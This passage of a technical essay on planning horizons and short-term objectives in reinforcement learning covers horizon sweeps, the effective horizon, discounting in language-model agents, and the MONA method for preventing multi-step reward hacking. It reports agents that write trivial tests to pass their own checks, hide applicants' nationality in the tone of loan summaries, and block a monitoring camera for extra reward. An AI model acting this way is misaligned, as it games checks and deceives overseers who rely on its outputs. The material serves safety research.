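Evidence from board games also shows that more search per move can slow learning even when the model is perfect. Ota and colleagues trained AlphaZero on 9×9 Go with different numbers of simulations per move. They kept the total number of simulated moves the same, so a larger search left less computation for playing games and updating the network. The table gives win rates against a fixed opponent:

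| Simulations per move | After 800 million simulated moves | After 4,800 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 18% |
| 4 | 61% | 85% |
| 8 | 69% | 86% |
| 16 | 57% | 89% |
| 32 | 34% | 83% |
| 64 | 15% | 72% |

AlphaZero performed best with 8 simulations per move when it had less training, and with 16 when it had six times as much. Model error can't explain why performance declined above those numbers, because AlphaZero searches with the exact rules of the game rather than a learned model.

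Ota and colleagues also trained an agent called KLENT without search. It learns the value of each move directly and changes its policy gradually. It reached an average win rate of 50% across five board games after 75 million simulated moves, while the best competing method, a version of AlphaZero designed for small searches, needed 300 million. In 9×9 Go, KLENT won 89% of games after 800 million simulated moves.

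KLENT doesn't look ahead in training, but its objective is still long-term. Its only reward comes at the end of the game, with no discounting, and its value targets draw on later positions from the games it has played. When Ota and colleagues computed targets from only one move ahead, performance fell, especially in Go and in Hex, where players try to connect opposite sides of the board.

Searching during play still raised KLENT's win rate in 9×9 Go, although the agent had trained without search. Ota and colleagues caution that their results concern efficient learning, and that agents trained with search might still end up stronger if given far more computation.

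## Testing what a short horizon costs on a given task

Horizon sweeps on agents such as TD-MPC show that the best planning horizon varies by task, so a developer usually has to measure directly how much a short one reduces return. One sweep isn't enough, because a change in return could come from the lookahead, the search, the model or the terminal value.

### A procedure for measuring the cost

1. Fix the discount factor and the action repeat, and score every agent by its total reward over whole episodes. If γ changed along with H, the agents would have different objectives, and the results would mix the two effects.
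2. Train an agent at its usual horizon, then change H only when it acts. The model and value function stay the same, so any change in return comes from planning.
3. Retrain the agent from scratch at each H. The horizon affects which experience the agent collects, and therefore what its model and value function learn. Changing H only at test time misses this.
4. At each H, increase the number of candidate sequences and search rounds until the return stops rising. This rules out a search that is too small for the longer plans.
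5. Retune the settings that interact with H, such as exploration noise and the length of the model's training sequences, with the same number of trials at each H. Otherwise the horizon that the default settings suit has an advantage.
6. Repeat the sweep with the true simulator in place of the learned model. Any loss that remains can't come from the model's errors during planning.
7. Repeat the sweep without the terminal value. This measures the cost of a truncated objective, provided distant rewards can't influence the plan in another way. TD-MPC also considers action sequences from a policy that it trained on its value function, so the developer would have to remove those sequences too.

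Retraining an agent with a different horizon can give a different result from changing the horizon only at test time. Park, Myung and colleagues trained VIGOR, their version of TD-MPC2, with horizons of 3, 5 and 10 steps on two tasks, spinning an object with a finger and opening a door. Final returns were similar for all three horizons, but agents with longer horizons learned more slowly. The 86% drop on the finger task in *HaM-World* was for a different agent whose horizon was changed only at test time, so it doesn't show how well an agent trained with 20-step plans would do.

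When an agent plans without a terminal value, test results can depend on its starting position. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) tested a driving agent that learns to imitate an expert, using a learned cost instead of a reward. Without a terminal value, the agent did better with longer plans. But many agents that started facing the wrong way drove around at random, because the cost did little to guide them back to situations the expert had been in. A test that used only ordinary starting positions would have missed this failure.

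A short horizon's drawbacks can also show up under disturbances. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) varied how far ahead a safety filter predicts when it corrects a controller's actions. With a horizon of 1 step, the success rate tended to fall as disturbances became stronger. A horizon of 50 steps could make the filter too cautious, and 25 steps gave the most consistent results. The paper tested a safety filter rather than a planner, but developers of planners should also run the horizon sweep under the conditions the agent will face in use.

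### A worked example

Suppose a developer gets these scores, which are invented:

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Random policy | 50 |
| H = 3, with terminal value | 800 |
| H = 12, with terminal value | 840 |
| H = 3, without terminal value | 300 |

The achievable gain is 790 points, the difference between the best agent's score and the random policy's. Planning 3 steps ahead instead of 12 loses 40 points, or 5% of that gain. Removing the terminal value as well loses 540 points, or 68%. In this example, shortening the lookahead therefore reduces performance much less than truncating the objective, which ignores rewards beyond the horizon.

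Subtracting the random policy's score can change the result considerably. If random actions scored 600 points, the same 40-point loss would be 17% of the achievable gain. The 840 is only the best score among the horizons tested, so the true loss is larger if an untested horizon would score higher.

Estimating the 5% loss precisely takes many training runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 40 points, five runs per horizon give a 95% confidence interval of about −18 to 98 points for the 40-point loss, so the true loss could be zero or about 12%. With 20 runs per horizon, the interval narrows to between 14 and 66 points, or about 2% to 8%. Five runs would be enough to show the loss from the truncated objective clearly.

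### How a sweep can mislead

- A fixed number of candidate sequences penalises long plans. A developer with a fixed computing budget may still want to know which horizon works best within it, but that result doesn't show how much useful information the extra steps contain.
- A trained agent has adapted to its original horizon, so a test-time sweep tends to favour horizons near it.
- Comparisons between agents may not use their standard horizons. *HaM-World* ran TD-MPC2 with 5-step plans instead of the official 3, and DreamerV3 with 8-step imagined rollouts instead of 15.
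- With few training runs, the best of several horizons may have won by chance, so the developer should confirm the choice with new runs.
- Stopping training early can favour short horizons. In VIGOR's case, it would have made the slower learning at 10 steps look like a lasting loss.
- Action repeat hides how much real time a plan covers.
- A mistake in the value function can look like a cost of short lookahead. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026), performance dropped substantially on every task tested when the value function ignored the fact that episodes end.

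### Predicting which tasks need more lookahead

A full set of sweeps takes a lot of compute, so it helps to know in advance which tasks are likely to need long plans. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proposed a measure of how hard a task is to learn, called the effective horizon. Janner and colleagues use the same name for the discount horizon, which is a different quantity.

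Their definition uses a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), which finds a good action for each step of the episode in turn:

1. From the current state, try every possible sequence of k actions.
2. After each sequence, act at random until the episode ends. Do this m times and average the returns.
3. Keep the first action of the best sequence, move to the next step and repeat.

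If an episode has T steps and each step offers A actions, GORP needs T² × A^k × m environment steps in total. Since m = A^(log_A m), this equals T² × A^(k + log_A m). The effective horizon is the smallest possible value of

k + log_A m

that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. For example, if a task has 3 actions and GORP needs k = 1 and m = 81, the effective horizon is 1 + 4 = 5.

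The effective horizon is about as long as the episode when only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward, and close to 1 when every correct action earns an immediate reward. It stays close to 1 even if the agent receives all those rewards at the end of the episode, because the random rollouts continue to the end and still show which first action was better. A task therefore becomes hard when a good action makes little difference to the return unless many later actions are also right, not necessarily when the reward is delayed.

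### How well the effective horizon predicts learning

Laidlaw and colleagues computed upper bounds on the effective horizon for 155 deterministic benchmark problems: 67 from Atari games, 55 from the video-game benchmark Procgen and 33 from MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds. They had to list every reachable state and the result of every action, so they limited episodes to between 10 and 200 steps.

In 104 of 155 problems, an agent can play optimally by always choosing the action that would earn the most if it acted at random afterwards. PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm, solved 80 of these 104 problems within 5 million steps, but only 15 of the other 51.

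The effective horizon also predicted how much experience algorithms needed. Among the problems PPO solved, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual number of steps was 0.81. For DQN, another model-free algorithm, it was 0.74. The two algorithms' own results correlated about as strongly with each other, at 0.77. The typical prediction was still wrong by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN, so the effective horizon is better for ranking tasks than for estimating training time.

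It also predicted correctly in 86% of cases whether each algorithm would solve a problem at all. Always predicting success would have been right in 61% of cases for PPO and 75% for DQN. The 86% is somewhat optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best cut-off using the same problems.

Laidlaw and colleagues also computed the effective planning window, which is how far an agent must look ahead to play optimally if it ignores all later rewards, as it does with a truncated objective. The table compares this window with the lookahead needed when the exact value of random play serves as the terminal value. This comparison is more useful than the previous one to a developer choosing a planning horizon. The agent acts twice a second in all these games except Montezuma's Revenge, where it acts slightly more often.

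| Game | Episode length | Lookahead needed with terminal value | Lookahead needed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 70 | 1 | 66 |
| Crazy Climber | 30 | 1 | 18 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Ms. Pacman | 20 | 11 | 11 |
| Kangaroo | 30 | 21 | 23 |
| Breakout | 200 | 105 | 108 |
| Pong | 100 | 42 | 25 |

In the first three games, a terminal value replaces nearly all of the lookahead, even though it comes from random play. It helps little or not at all in Ms. Pacman, Kangaroo and Breakout, and in Pong it is worse than having none. A value function that reflects better play might help more in these four games. The numbers are also high because the test requires perfect play, and an agent might do almost as well with a much shorter plan.

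The effective horizon has other limits. It applies only to deterministic tasks with a fixed set of actions, and computing it requires a complete table of the task. It also doesn't account for an agent's ability to reuse a skill in similar states. In a 30-step version of Pong, it implied that learning would take about 5 billion steps, but PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000, perhaps because they learned how to hit the ball and reused that skill. The tests also measured how quickly model-free algorithms learn, not how much a short horizon hurts a planner's performance.

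A developer with a simulator can run a rough check without a complete table. The developer starts from states in recorded episodes, tries several first actions in each, follows the current policy to the end of the episode, and compares the full returns to find the best action. If a different action often has the highest total reward over the first few steps, a truncated objective is likely to reduce performance. If a different action also often ranks highest when the terminal value is added to those rewards, a short plan may reduce performance even with the value function. The results depend on the current policy, so the check is worth repeating as the policy improves.

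### Learned values can fail on long tasks

The terminal values in the table above are exact, but an agent has to learn its own. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) found in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* that learned values can get worse as tasks get longer, even with a very large dataset.

Park and colleagues studied offline agents that learn to reach specified goals from recordings alone. The four simulated tasks were arranging eight cubes with a robot arm, solving puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons, and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. The data sets contained up to 1 billion steps, about 1,000 times the usual size. To rule out other causes of failure, they gave the agents the exact state instead of images and used only goals that the recordings prepared them for.

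None of the four standard methods tested solved all the tasks. On the 20-button puzzle, SAC+BC, a version of soft actor-critic that stays close to the recorded actions, succeeded in 17% of attempts with 1 million steps of data and 16% with 1 billion. Nearly all of its successes came from one of the five test goals. Larger networks, with up to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but did not solve them.

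The same methods generally improved with more data on easier versions of the tasks with two cubes or 16 buttons. Park and colleagues conclude that task length is the main obstacle. But adding cubes or buttons also increases the number of possible arrangements, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

In a simpler and clearer experiment, Park and colleagues compared two versions of DQN on a task where the agent has to pass through a line of up to 4,096 states. It must choose the right one of two actions in each state, and any mistake sends it back to the start. One version updates each value using the next state's value, while the other uses the sum of 64 rewards and the value 64 steps later. Both had data that covered every state and action evenly.

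The one-step version's performance fell faster as the line got longer, and its values were much less accurate. The errors grew with distance from the goal because each value is estimated from the values after it, including their errors. But both versions had similar training losses, because the loss measures only whether neighbouring estimates are consistent. A low training loss therefore doesn't show that a terminal value is accurate.

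Park and colleagues then tried two ways of shortening these chains on the four main tasks. One uses 25 or 50 rewards in each value update. The other splits the policy into a part that picks a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead and a part that chooses the actions to reach it. Their own method, SHARSA, does both. The table gives success rates with 1 billion steps of data, or 100 million for the maze.

| Task | SAC+BC | SAC+BC with multi-step updates | Imitation with subgoals | SHARSA |
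|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 27% | 21% |
| 20-button puzzle | 16% | 71% | 5% | 96% |
| 24-button puzzle | 16% | 36% | 4% | 71% |
| Humanoid maze | 36% | 91% | 27% | 53% |

Multi-step value updates helped greatly on three tasks, which supports the idea that value errors had been limiting performance. They didn't help on the eight-cube task, where only agents that used subgoals succeeded at all, so a long task can also make the policy itself hard to learn. More data didn't always help either, as SHARSA's success rate on the eight-cube task fell from 36% with 100 million steps to 21% with 1 billion.

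### What this means for planners with a terminal value

Park and colleagues tested only model-free agents and left model-based ones to future work. Their agents also couldn't collect new experience to correct their mistakes, whereas TD-MPC2 can when it learns online. Still, TD-MPC2 trains its value function with one-step updates, so the same errors could build up in its terminal value.

The discount factor γ limits how far errors in the terminal value can build up. If every update uses n rewards and adds the same error b, the total error approaches b/(1 − γ^n). With one-step updates, that is 100b when γ = 0.99 and 1,000b when γ = 0.999. A developer who raises γ to make an agent pursue more distant rewards may therefore get a much less accurate terminal value. At γ = 0.999, using 50 rewards per update would reduce the total error from 1,000b to about 20b if b stayed the same.

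On long tasks, changing how the agent learns its values is more promising than planning further ahead when acting. When γ = 0.999, even a 50-step plan's score includes 95% of the terminal value's error. Multi-step value updates also have a drawback, because the learned values can reflect poor choices in the recorded data, or the model's errors if the model predicts the rewards.

### Whether common benchmarks are long enough

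A task with long episodes may still be a poor test of lookahead. On many robot-control tasks, the agent earns reward throughout, so it can do well without planning far ahead. Laidlaw and colleagues ran GORP on seven Atari games with episodes of up to 27,000 steps. GORP tried only single actions followed by random play, yet it beat both PPO and DQN on two games and at least one of those algorithms on three more.

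Hamrick and colleagues also question whether popular benchmarks require sophisticated reasoning, so good results with 3-step plans on these tasks are weak evidence about tasks where early choices matter much later. Park and colleagues add that researchers in offline reinforcement learning usually work with 1 to 5 million steps of data, and that success at this scale may not carry over to harder tasks with far more data.

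Benchmarks with longer tasks exist for other kinds of agents. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) tests language-model agents on command-line tasks that took 89 minutes per run on average. In July 2026, the best of 17 models passed 28% of them. These agents don't have a planning horizon that a developer can set to 3 or 12 steps, so the results don't measure how much a short horizon hurts performance. But the benchmark gives credit for partial progress. Doing the same in a horizon sweep would show where in a task agents with short plans begin to fail.

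A developer can also lengthen the same task in stages, for example by moving the goal from 25 steps away to 50 and then 100, and repeat the horizon sweep at each distance. If the performance gap between short and long plans grows with distance, a small gap on the shortest version is a poor guide to the gap on the longest.

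## Shortening the objective instead of the lookahead

An agent that plans only a few steps ahead can still pursue distant rewards through its terminal value. A horizon sweep may therefore show that the agent loses very little by planning only a few steps ahead, without showing that an agent with short-term goals would do as well.

### The difference in a simple example

Suppose an agent can either end the episode now for a reward of 1 or wait 20 steps for a reward of 10. With γ = 0.99, the later reward is worth 10 × 0.99²⁰, or about 8.2, so waiting is better.

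If an agent plans three steps ahead, waiting earns no reward within those steps. But an accurate terminal value adds about 8.4 for the state at the end of the plan, or 8.2 after discounting over the three steps, so the agent waits. It would still wait if the terminal value were far too low, as long as it stayed above about 1.03. Without a terminal value, waiting scores 0, and the agent takes the reward of 1 unless it plans at least 21 steps ahead.

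TD-MPC2's good results with three-step plans show that a learned value function can replace most of the lookahead, but not that later rewards are unimportant. Removing the terminal value can hurt performance much more than shortening the plan. Dreamer failed on the acrobot and hopper tasks without its value function, although PlaNet's planner did well on several tasks with the true simulator and no terminal value.

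The same reasoning applies to unwanted behaviour. If blocking a camera lets an agent collect more reward 20 steps later, its value function can learn this during training. A three-step planner may then block the camera, even though the reward comes well beyond the end of its plan.

### Four ways to shorten an objective

A developer who wants an agent to ignore distant rewards has to change what the agent optimises. The table shows the effect of four such changes on the example. Any terminal value is learned under the same discount factor that the plan uses.

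| Agent | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Three-step plan, terminal value, γ = 0.99 | 8.2 | waits |
| Lower discount, γ = 0.9 | 1.2 | waits |
| Lower discount, γ = 0.8 | 0.12 | takes 1 |
| Three-step plan, no terminal value | 0 | takes 1 |
| Training episodes of 10 steps | 0 | takes 1 |
| Reward for each step alone (γ = 0) | 0 | takes 1 |

A lower discount factor γ reduces the weight the agent gives to distant rewards but sets no cut-off, so a large enough distant reward can always outweigh a small immediate one. With γ = 0.8, for example, the agent would still wait for a reward of 100.

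Removing the terminal value does create a cut-off beyond which no reward counts, however large. But the cut-off moves forward as the agent replans. If an agent with five-step plans happened to wait for 16 steps, the reward of 10 would fall within its planning horizon and the agent would start to pursue it.

With short episodes, the cut-off is at a fixed time, so the agent plans for a shorter future as the end approaches. Short episodes shorten the objective only if training treats the end of the episode as final. If the learner adds an estimated value for the last state, the objective again includes rewards after the cut-off.

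*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when an agent learns only from fixed-length segments of recorded data, good and bad policies can become indistinguishable, even with unlimited data. Researchers also use the term "horizon reduction" for the multi-step value updates that Park and colleagues tested, but those updates leave the optimal values unchanged.

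The most extreme way to shorten the objective is to reward each step alone. The agent then takes whatever action scores best immediately, so any foresight has to be built into the reward. This could hurt the performance of language-model agents, which work in turns, sending a message or using a tool and then reading the response. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) attributes the gains from training over many turns mainly to agents getting better at carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors, rather than to consistently better single actions.

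### Experiments that vary the discount

Most deep-learning experiments on shorter objectives change γ and then score the agent by its total reward or success rate. They therefore measure how a short-term objective affects long-term performance.

Amit and colleagues trained TD3, a model-free method, on simulated robots, with 20 training runs per setting. With 200,000 steps of experience, a γ of about 0.99 worked best. With less experience, lower values generally did better, such as γ = 0.8 on the four-legged Ant task. Because results varied so much between tasks, Amit and colleagues recommend searching for the best γ on each one.

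A lower γ helps here by reducing overfitting, which may also be possible without shortening the objective. When Amit and colleagues kept γ at 0.999 and penalised large network weights, the gain was smaller than that from lowering γ on some tasks and larger on others.

More recent results also show that a lower γ can help. In *Three Steps at a Time* (2026), γ = 0.95 beat 0.99 on all four offline robot-arm tasks tested. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), where an agent adjusts the settings of an evolutionary algorithm, a larger γ made planning over long horizons easier but learning less stable.

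In experiments with language-model agents, a higher γ mostly gives better results, especially on longer tasks. The table gives success rates or average scores from three papers, in percent. The AppWorld rows are for language models of different sizes.

| Task | Lower γ | Higher γ |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems, at most 3 turns | 45.4 (γ = 0.5) | 46.2 (γ = 1) |
| ALFWorld, household tasks in text | 95.6 (γ = 0.8) | 96.9 (γ = 0.99) |
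| WebShop, online shopping | 76.3 (γ = 0.8) | 81.0 (γ = 0.99) |
| AppWorld, 4 billion parameters | 68.5 (γ = 0.95) | 71.5 (γ = 1) |
| AppWorld, 9 billion | 68.2 (γ = 0.95) | 78.2 (γ = 1) |
| AppWorld, 35 billion | 65.1 (γ = 0.95) | 78.7 (γ = 1) |

*Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) reports the maths results, in which an intermediate γ of 0.9 did best, at 46.9. Even γ = 0.5 leaves the first turn of a three-turn task with a quarter of the final reward, so a small drop in performance is unsurprising. *Back to the Definition* (2026) reports the ALFWorld and WebShop results and explains that with a low γ, the first steps of a long task may receive too little reward to learn from.

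The AppWorld results come from *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). AppWorld agents use simulated apps to carry out requests such as changing an alarm, and each task has automatic checks on the result. Ma and colleagues rewarded each turn by the change in the share of checks passed, and added a reward for final success. Discounting still lowered performance, although they discounted only one of the two terms that guide training. The 3-point drop for the smallest model is close to the variation between training runs, but the drops for the larger models are clearer.

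Ma and colleagues attribute the losses to a "length tax". With γ = 0.95, the first turn of a successful 10-turn attempt receives 63% of the final reward, while the first turn of a successful 20-turn attempt receives 38%. The agent therefore learns to use fewer turns, even when the task needs more. With discounting, attempts by the two smaller models were 9% and 20% shorter than those of agents trained with a standard undiscounted method. The losses occurred mostly on medium and hard tasks.

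This pressure can help when the fastest solution is also the best. *GEM* (2025) trained a language model to guess a number between 1 and 50, telling it after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. Lower discount factors moved the agent towards binary search, which needs about 5.6 guesses. In *Learning to Explore* (2026), which rewards agents for gathering information, a low γ suppressed exploration and a γ near 1 caused too much.

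None of these experiments tests an objective with a hard cut-off. At γ = 0.95, the discount horizon is 20 turns, yet two of the three AppWorld agents lost 10 points or more. A stricter limit could lower scores further on long tasks, unless something other than the objective accounted for later consequences.

### How MONA uses approval as foresight

In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose having an overseer supply that foresight. They aim to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers don't want by combining two or more steps, none of which would be enough alone.

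In its basic form, MONA trains the agent to choose the action that maximises

immediate reward + approval.

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another model, but must judge the action without seeing its consequences. To train a neural network this way, the developer collects ordinary episodes and splits them into single steps, so that rewards from later steps never affect earlier actions. The developer then adds the approval to each step's reward and applies a standard learning algorithm.

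Approval serves much the same purpose as a terminal value. However, TD-MPC learns its terminal value from rewards the agent received, so the value can reflect any strategy that worked, including a reward hack. Approval reflects only what the overseer expects to work. In the earlier example, an overseer who foresees the reward of 10 can give waiting an approval of 8.2, and the agent will wait. If the overseer doesn't foresee it, waiting gets no approval and the agent takes the reward of 1, which is worse if the 10 is legitimate but better if it comes from tampering.

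Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the expected future return under optimal behaviour. If the approval instead reflects the future return of a weaker expert, MONA does at least as well as that expert. They also proved that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them. The MONA agent can still benefit from influencing the approval of its current action.

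### What happened in the three test environments

Two of the environments use a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and have two steps. In both, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning received the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning credited the first step with the second step's reward.

In the first environment, the agent writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. An automatic grader checks whether the tests are correct, but not whether they cover the problem. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it repeated one test that used an already sorted list, then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The agent trained with MONA earned less training reward but wrote better code, as measured by tests it never saw. Farquhar and colleagues had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer,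 because it was already too good at such problems for training to improve it.

In the second environment, the agent summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides from the summary alone. In this invented data, the correct decision always matches nationality but matches the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The reward is +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4.

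The agent given ordinary training exceeded 0.4 because it learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the stated nationality, this agent's performance fell sharply. The agent trained with MONA reached roughly 0.4, and the same change did not affect its performance.

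The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4×4 grid with two boxes, where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push in both boxes for twice the reward. Farquhar and colleagues varied the optimisation horizon from one step to the full episode. With accurate approval, the one-step agent behaved as intended, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera.

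When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without reward hacking. Longer horizons remained safe when the agent needed more boxes to block the camera. A developer normally won't know how many steps a reward hack takes, so these results don't establish a horizon length that is safe in general.

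MONA also made an agent that already blocked the camera every time unlearn the hack, about as quickly as a new agent learned the task. This suggests that MONA can remove hacks an agent has already learned as well as prevent it from discovering them.

Farquhar and colleagues built each environment around a flawed reward, which gives MONA an advantage when they score the agents by what the designers wanted, so these results don't show that shortening the objective generally loses little performance. If the reward is accurate, full-horizon training can find good strategies that no overseer would approve in advance. Their example is AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning move in Go that experts first took for a mistake. They expect such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA.

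### Whether an overseer can judge long-term merit

A MONA agent's performance is limited by how well its overseer can judge an action's long-term merit, and this may be hardest on the tasks where advanced agents would be most useful. Farquhar and colleagues reply that evaluating a plan is easier than inventing it and carrying it out, so an overseer can approve useful actions without being able to do the whole task. The overseer can also take much longer than the agent, for example by commissioning a research project. They accept that the agent will miss good strategies the overseer can't understand, in exchange for avoiding harmful ones.

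MONA also doesn't prevent an agent from learning to make bad actions look good, because misleading the overseer can take a single step. In the programming environment, an agent could write code that hard-codes the answers its tests expect. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect than multi-step ones, and recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

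Training on short-term rewards may still produce an agent with long-term aims. Language models, for example, learn to predict one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pursue a multi-step hack for reasons unrelated to this training, and claim only that MONA removes the incentive for it. A shorter horizon can also lead to a higher return. They give a small example where a one-step agent earns 91 and a two-step agent earns −91, because the path that looks better over two steps turns out worse.

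### How approval can bring long-term optimisation back

If approval depends on the results of an action, the agent can again benefit from setting up a later reward. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan environment by having a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary and using the reward for that decision as approval. The agent still trained on one step at a time, but it again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries.

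They therefore recommend that the overseer predict an action's usefulness without observing what follows. Asking a better forecaster can reintroduce the problem. For instance, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would earn that reward. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the final reward and calculates approval from it is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

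Only a narrow range of approval is therefore useful. It must reflect enough foresight for the agent to do the task, but that foresight must come from the overseer's understanding rather than from observed success.

### A later test with learned approval

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested whether a learned model could provide the approval. Heath first checked the results that Farquhar and colleagues had released for neural-network agents. The agent with ordinary training blocked the camera and hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent hacked the reward in 0% of cases and behaved as intended in 99.9%. This check confirms the published difference, but Heath did not independently repeat the training runs.

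Heath then replaced the perfect approval with two simple classifiers trained on example episodes. One predicted the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of reward hacking, and the difference between the two probabilities served as approval. The best agent never hacked the reward but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

The low success rate may reflect a poor approval signal, too little training or both. Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one training run. The fact that the agents didn't hack is also weak evidence of safety, because agents that rarely complete the task may not be able to hack it either. Training the same agents for a million steps would show whether they learn the intended behaviour or start blocking the camera.

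## Whether developers would keep horizons short

A limit on an agent's planning or goals makes people safer only if developers adopt and keep it. Many developers of control agents already have them plan only a few steps ahead because this works well. They have less reason to give agents short-term objectives, since customers want agents that finish long tasks and competitors can offer them.

### What a developer weighs

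A developer who lengthens a plan from 3 steps to 12 needs at least four times as many model predictions, and more if the search also has to grow. The return might rise by a few percent or fall.

A longer plan can take too long to compute even when computation is cheap. At TD-MPC's speed on Quadruped Run, a 20-step plan would take about 50 milliseconds per decision. The arm in Orsula's air-hockey task needs a command every 20 milliseconds, so a planner that slow would need faster hardware, a smaller search or a longer action repeat.

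A longer plan also needs a model that stays accurate further ahead, which usually takes more training data. But if the model is already good and real experience is hard to collect, simulating more steps may take fewer resources than collecting more data.

Customers have little reason to care how many steps ahead an agent plans. Someone who orders a working program wants it finished. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead may finish it if it has a good terminal value, but an agent whose objective ignores every reward after those steps probably won't. Commercial pressure therefore mainly affects how far ahead the objective counts rewards.

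### Whether short lookahead will last

When several horizons give similar returns, a developer can choose the one that needs the least computation. Short horizons will probably remain common in fast robot control, where delay matters and rewards come often.

It is less certain that developers would keep horizons short when rewards are rare and the agent has time to think, as in Go. Longer plans should also become more attractive if models improve faster than value functions, as in the earlier toy calculation. NEUBAY already benefits from training rollouts of several hundred steps, and cheaper computation would let developers run larger searches.

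Developers could switch to longer plans very easily, because the horizon is a setting of the planner. *HaM-World* varied it without retraining the agents. If a developer's safety argument depends on short plans, it may stop applying once longer plans score better, because the developer would then have a reason to lengthen the horizon.

### Whether a safer design can compete

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) asks whether each proposal would be competitive as well as safe. A proposal is training competitive if developers could produce the system about as easily as the alternatives, and performance competitive if the finished system could do what people want advanced AI to do. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses similar criteria and calls the added burden of a safer approach an alignment tax.

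A short planning horizon easily meets the first criterion because it saves computation. With a good terminal value, it also meets the second on many control tasks. But the terminal value makes the agent account for rewards beyond the horizon, so the most competitive short-horizon design also limits the agent's goals the least.

MONA limits the agent's incentives, but a person or model must judge every action. If a programming agent takes 200 actions per attempt and trains on 10,000 attempts, the overseer has to make 2 million judgments. Another model could make most of them cheaply, but that model's foresight would then limit the agent. A developer might accept these drawbacks in exchange for fewer reward hacks, but abandon the method if a competitor's agent could do noticeably more.

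### The argument that short-term AI is enough

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that developers could do without long-term goals and lose little. They doubt that AI systems will need long-term goals to be powerful in key domains. If systems did need them, a company or country that used only short-term systems would be at a severe disadvantage.

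They define short-term goals broadly. Winning a chess game, designing a bridge and writing software to a specification count as short-term, because people can judge each result on its own merits. Maximising a company's market value over a decade is a long-term goal. By this definition, even MuZero has a short-term goal when it plays Go for a reward that comes only at the end of the game.

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive supported by AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expect the second firm to have little advantage, because skill at processing information helps less as the future becomes harder to predict. A sophisticated weather model beats a simple rule over a few days, but its advantage shrinks over longer periods, and they expect business and politics to be similar.

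They also cite cognitive test scores from the Swedish army. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees earned three times as much as the doctors but scored only about 0.85 above average. This is weak evidence about AI because it shows whom companies hire, not how well a far more capable executive would perform.

Their argument about training is stronger. Suppose an agent receives a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. About 37% of attempts would avoid a dead end for 100 steps, but only 0.004% would for 1,000, so the agent would rarely receive a reward to learn from. Developers can reduce this problem by rewarding partial progress. Many mistakes are also reversible, especially in software, and a pretrained language model starts with useful skills.

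Barak and Edelman also argue that short-term training removes the incentive for some long-term schemes. They imagine a programming agent that writes the tests for its own later work. It could submit a faulty test, accept a low reward for it and earn high rewards afterwards. They don't expect this to happen if training rewards each task separately. MONA's programming experiment supports this, since the agent learned to write trivial tests only when training credited it with the later reward. The protection disappears if the developer starts rewarding whole projects.

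One reader objected in a reply below the essay that an AI system needs to find only one long-term strategy that gives it a significant advantage over people, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy exists. This objection is stronger against their conclusion about loss of control than against their claim about competition, because most firms could do well with short-term AI even if a few exceptional strategies existed, as long as no competitor found one.

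The other reader argued that scientists and engineers need long-term plans too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem in topology, before it was clear that it would work, and Grigori Perelman later completed the proof. A good software engineer plans a program's structure early, while many executives focus on the next quarter. If this is right, an AI with only short-term goals could be a worse engineer, even though Barak and Edelman expect AI to be most useful in engineering.

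### The argument for a ban

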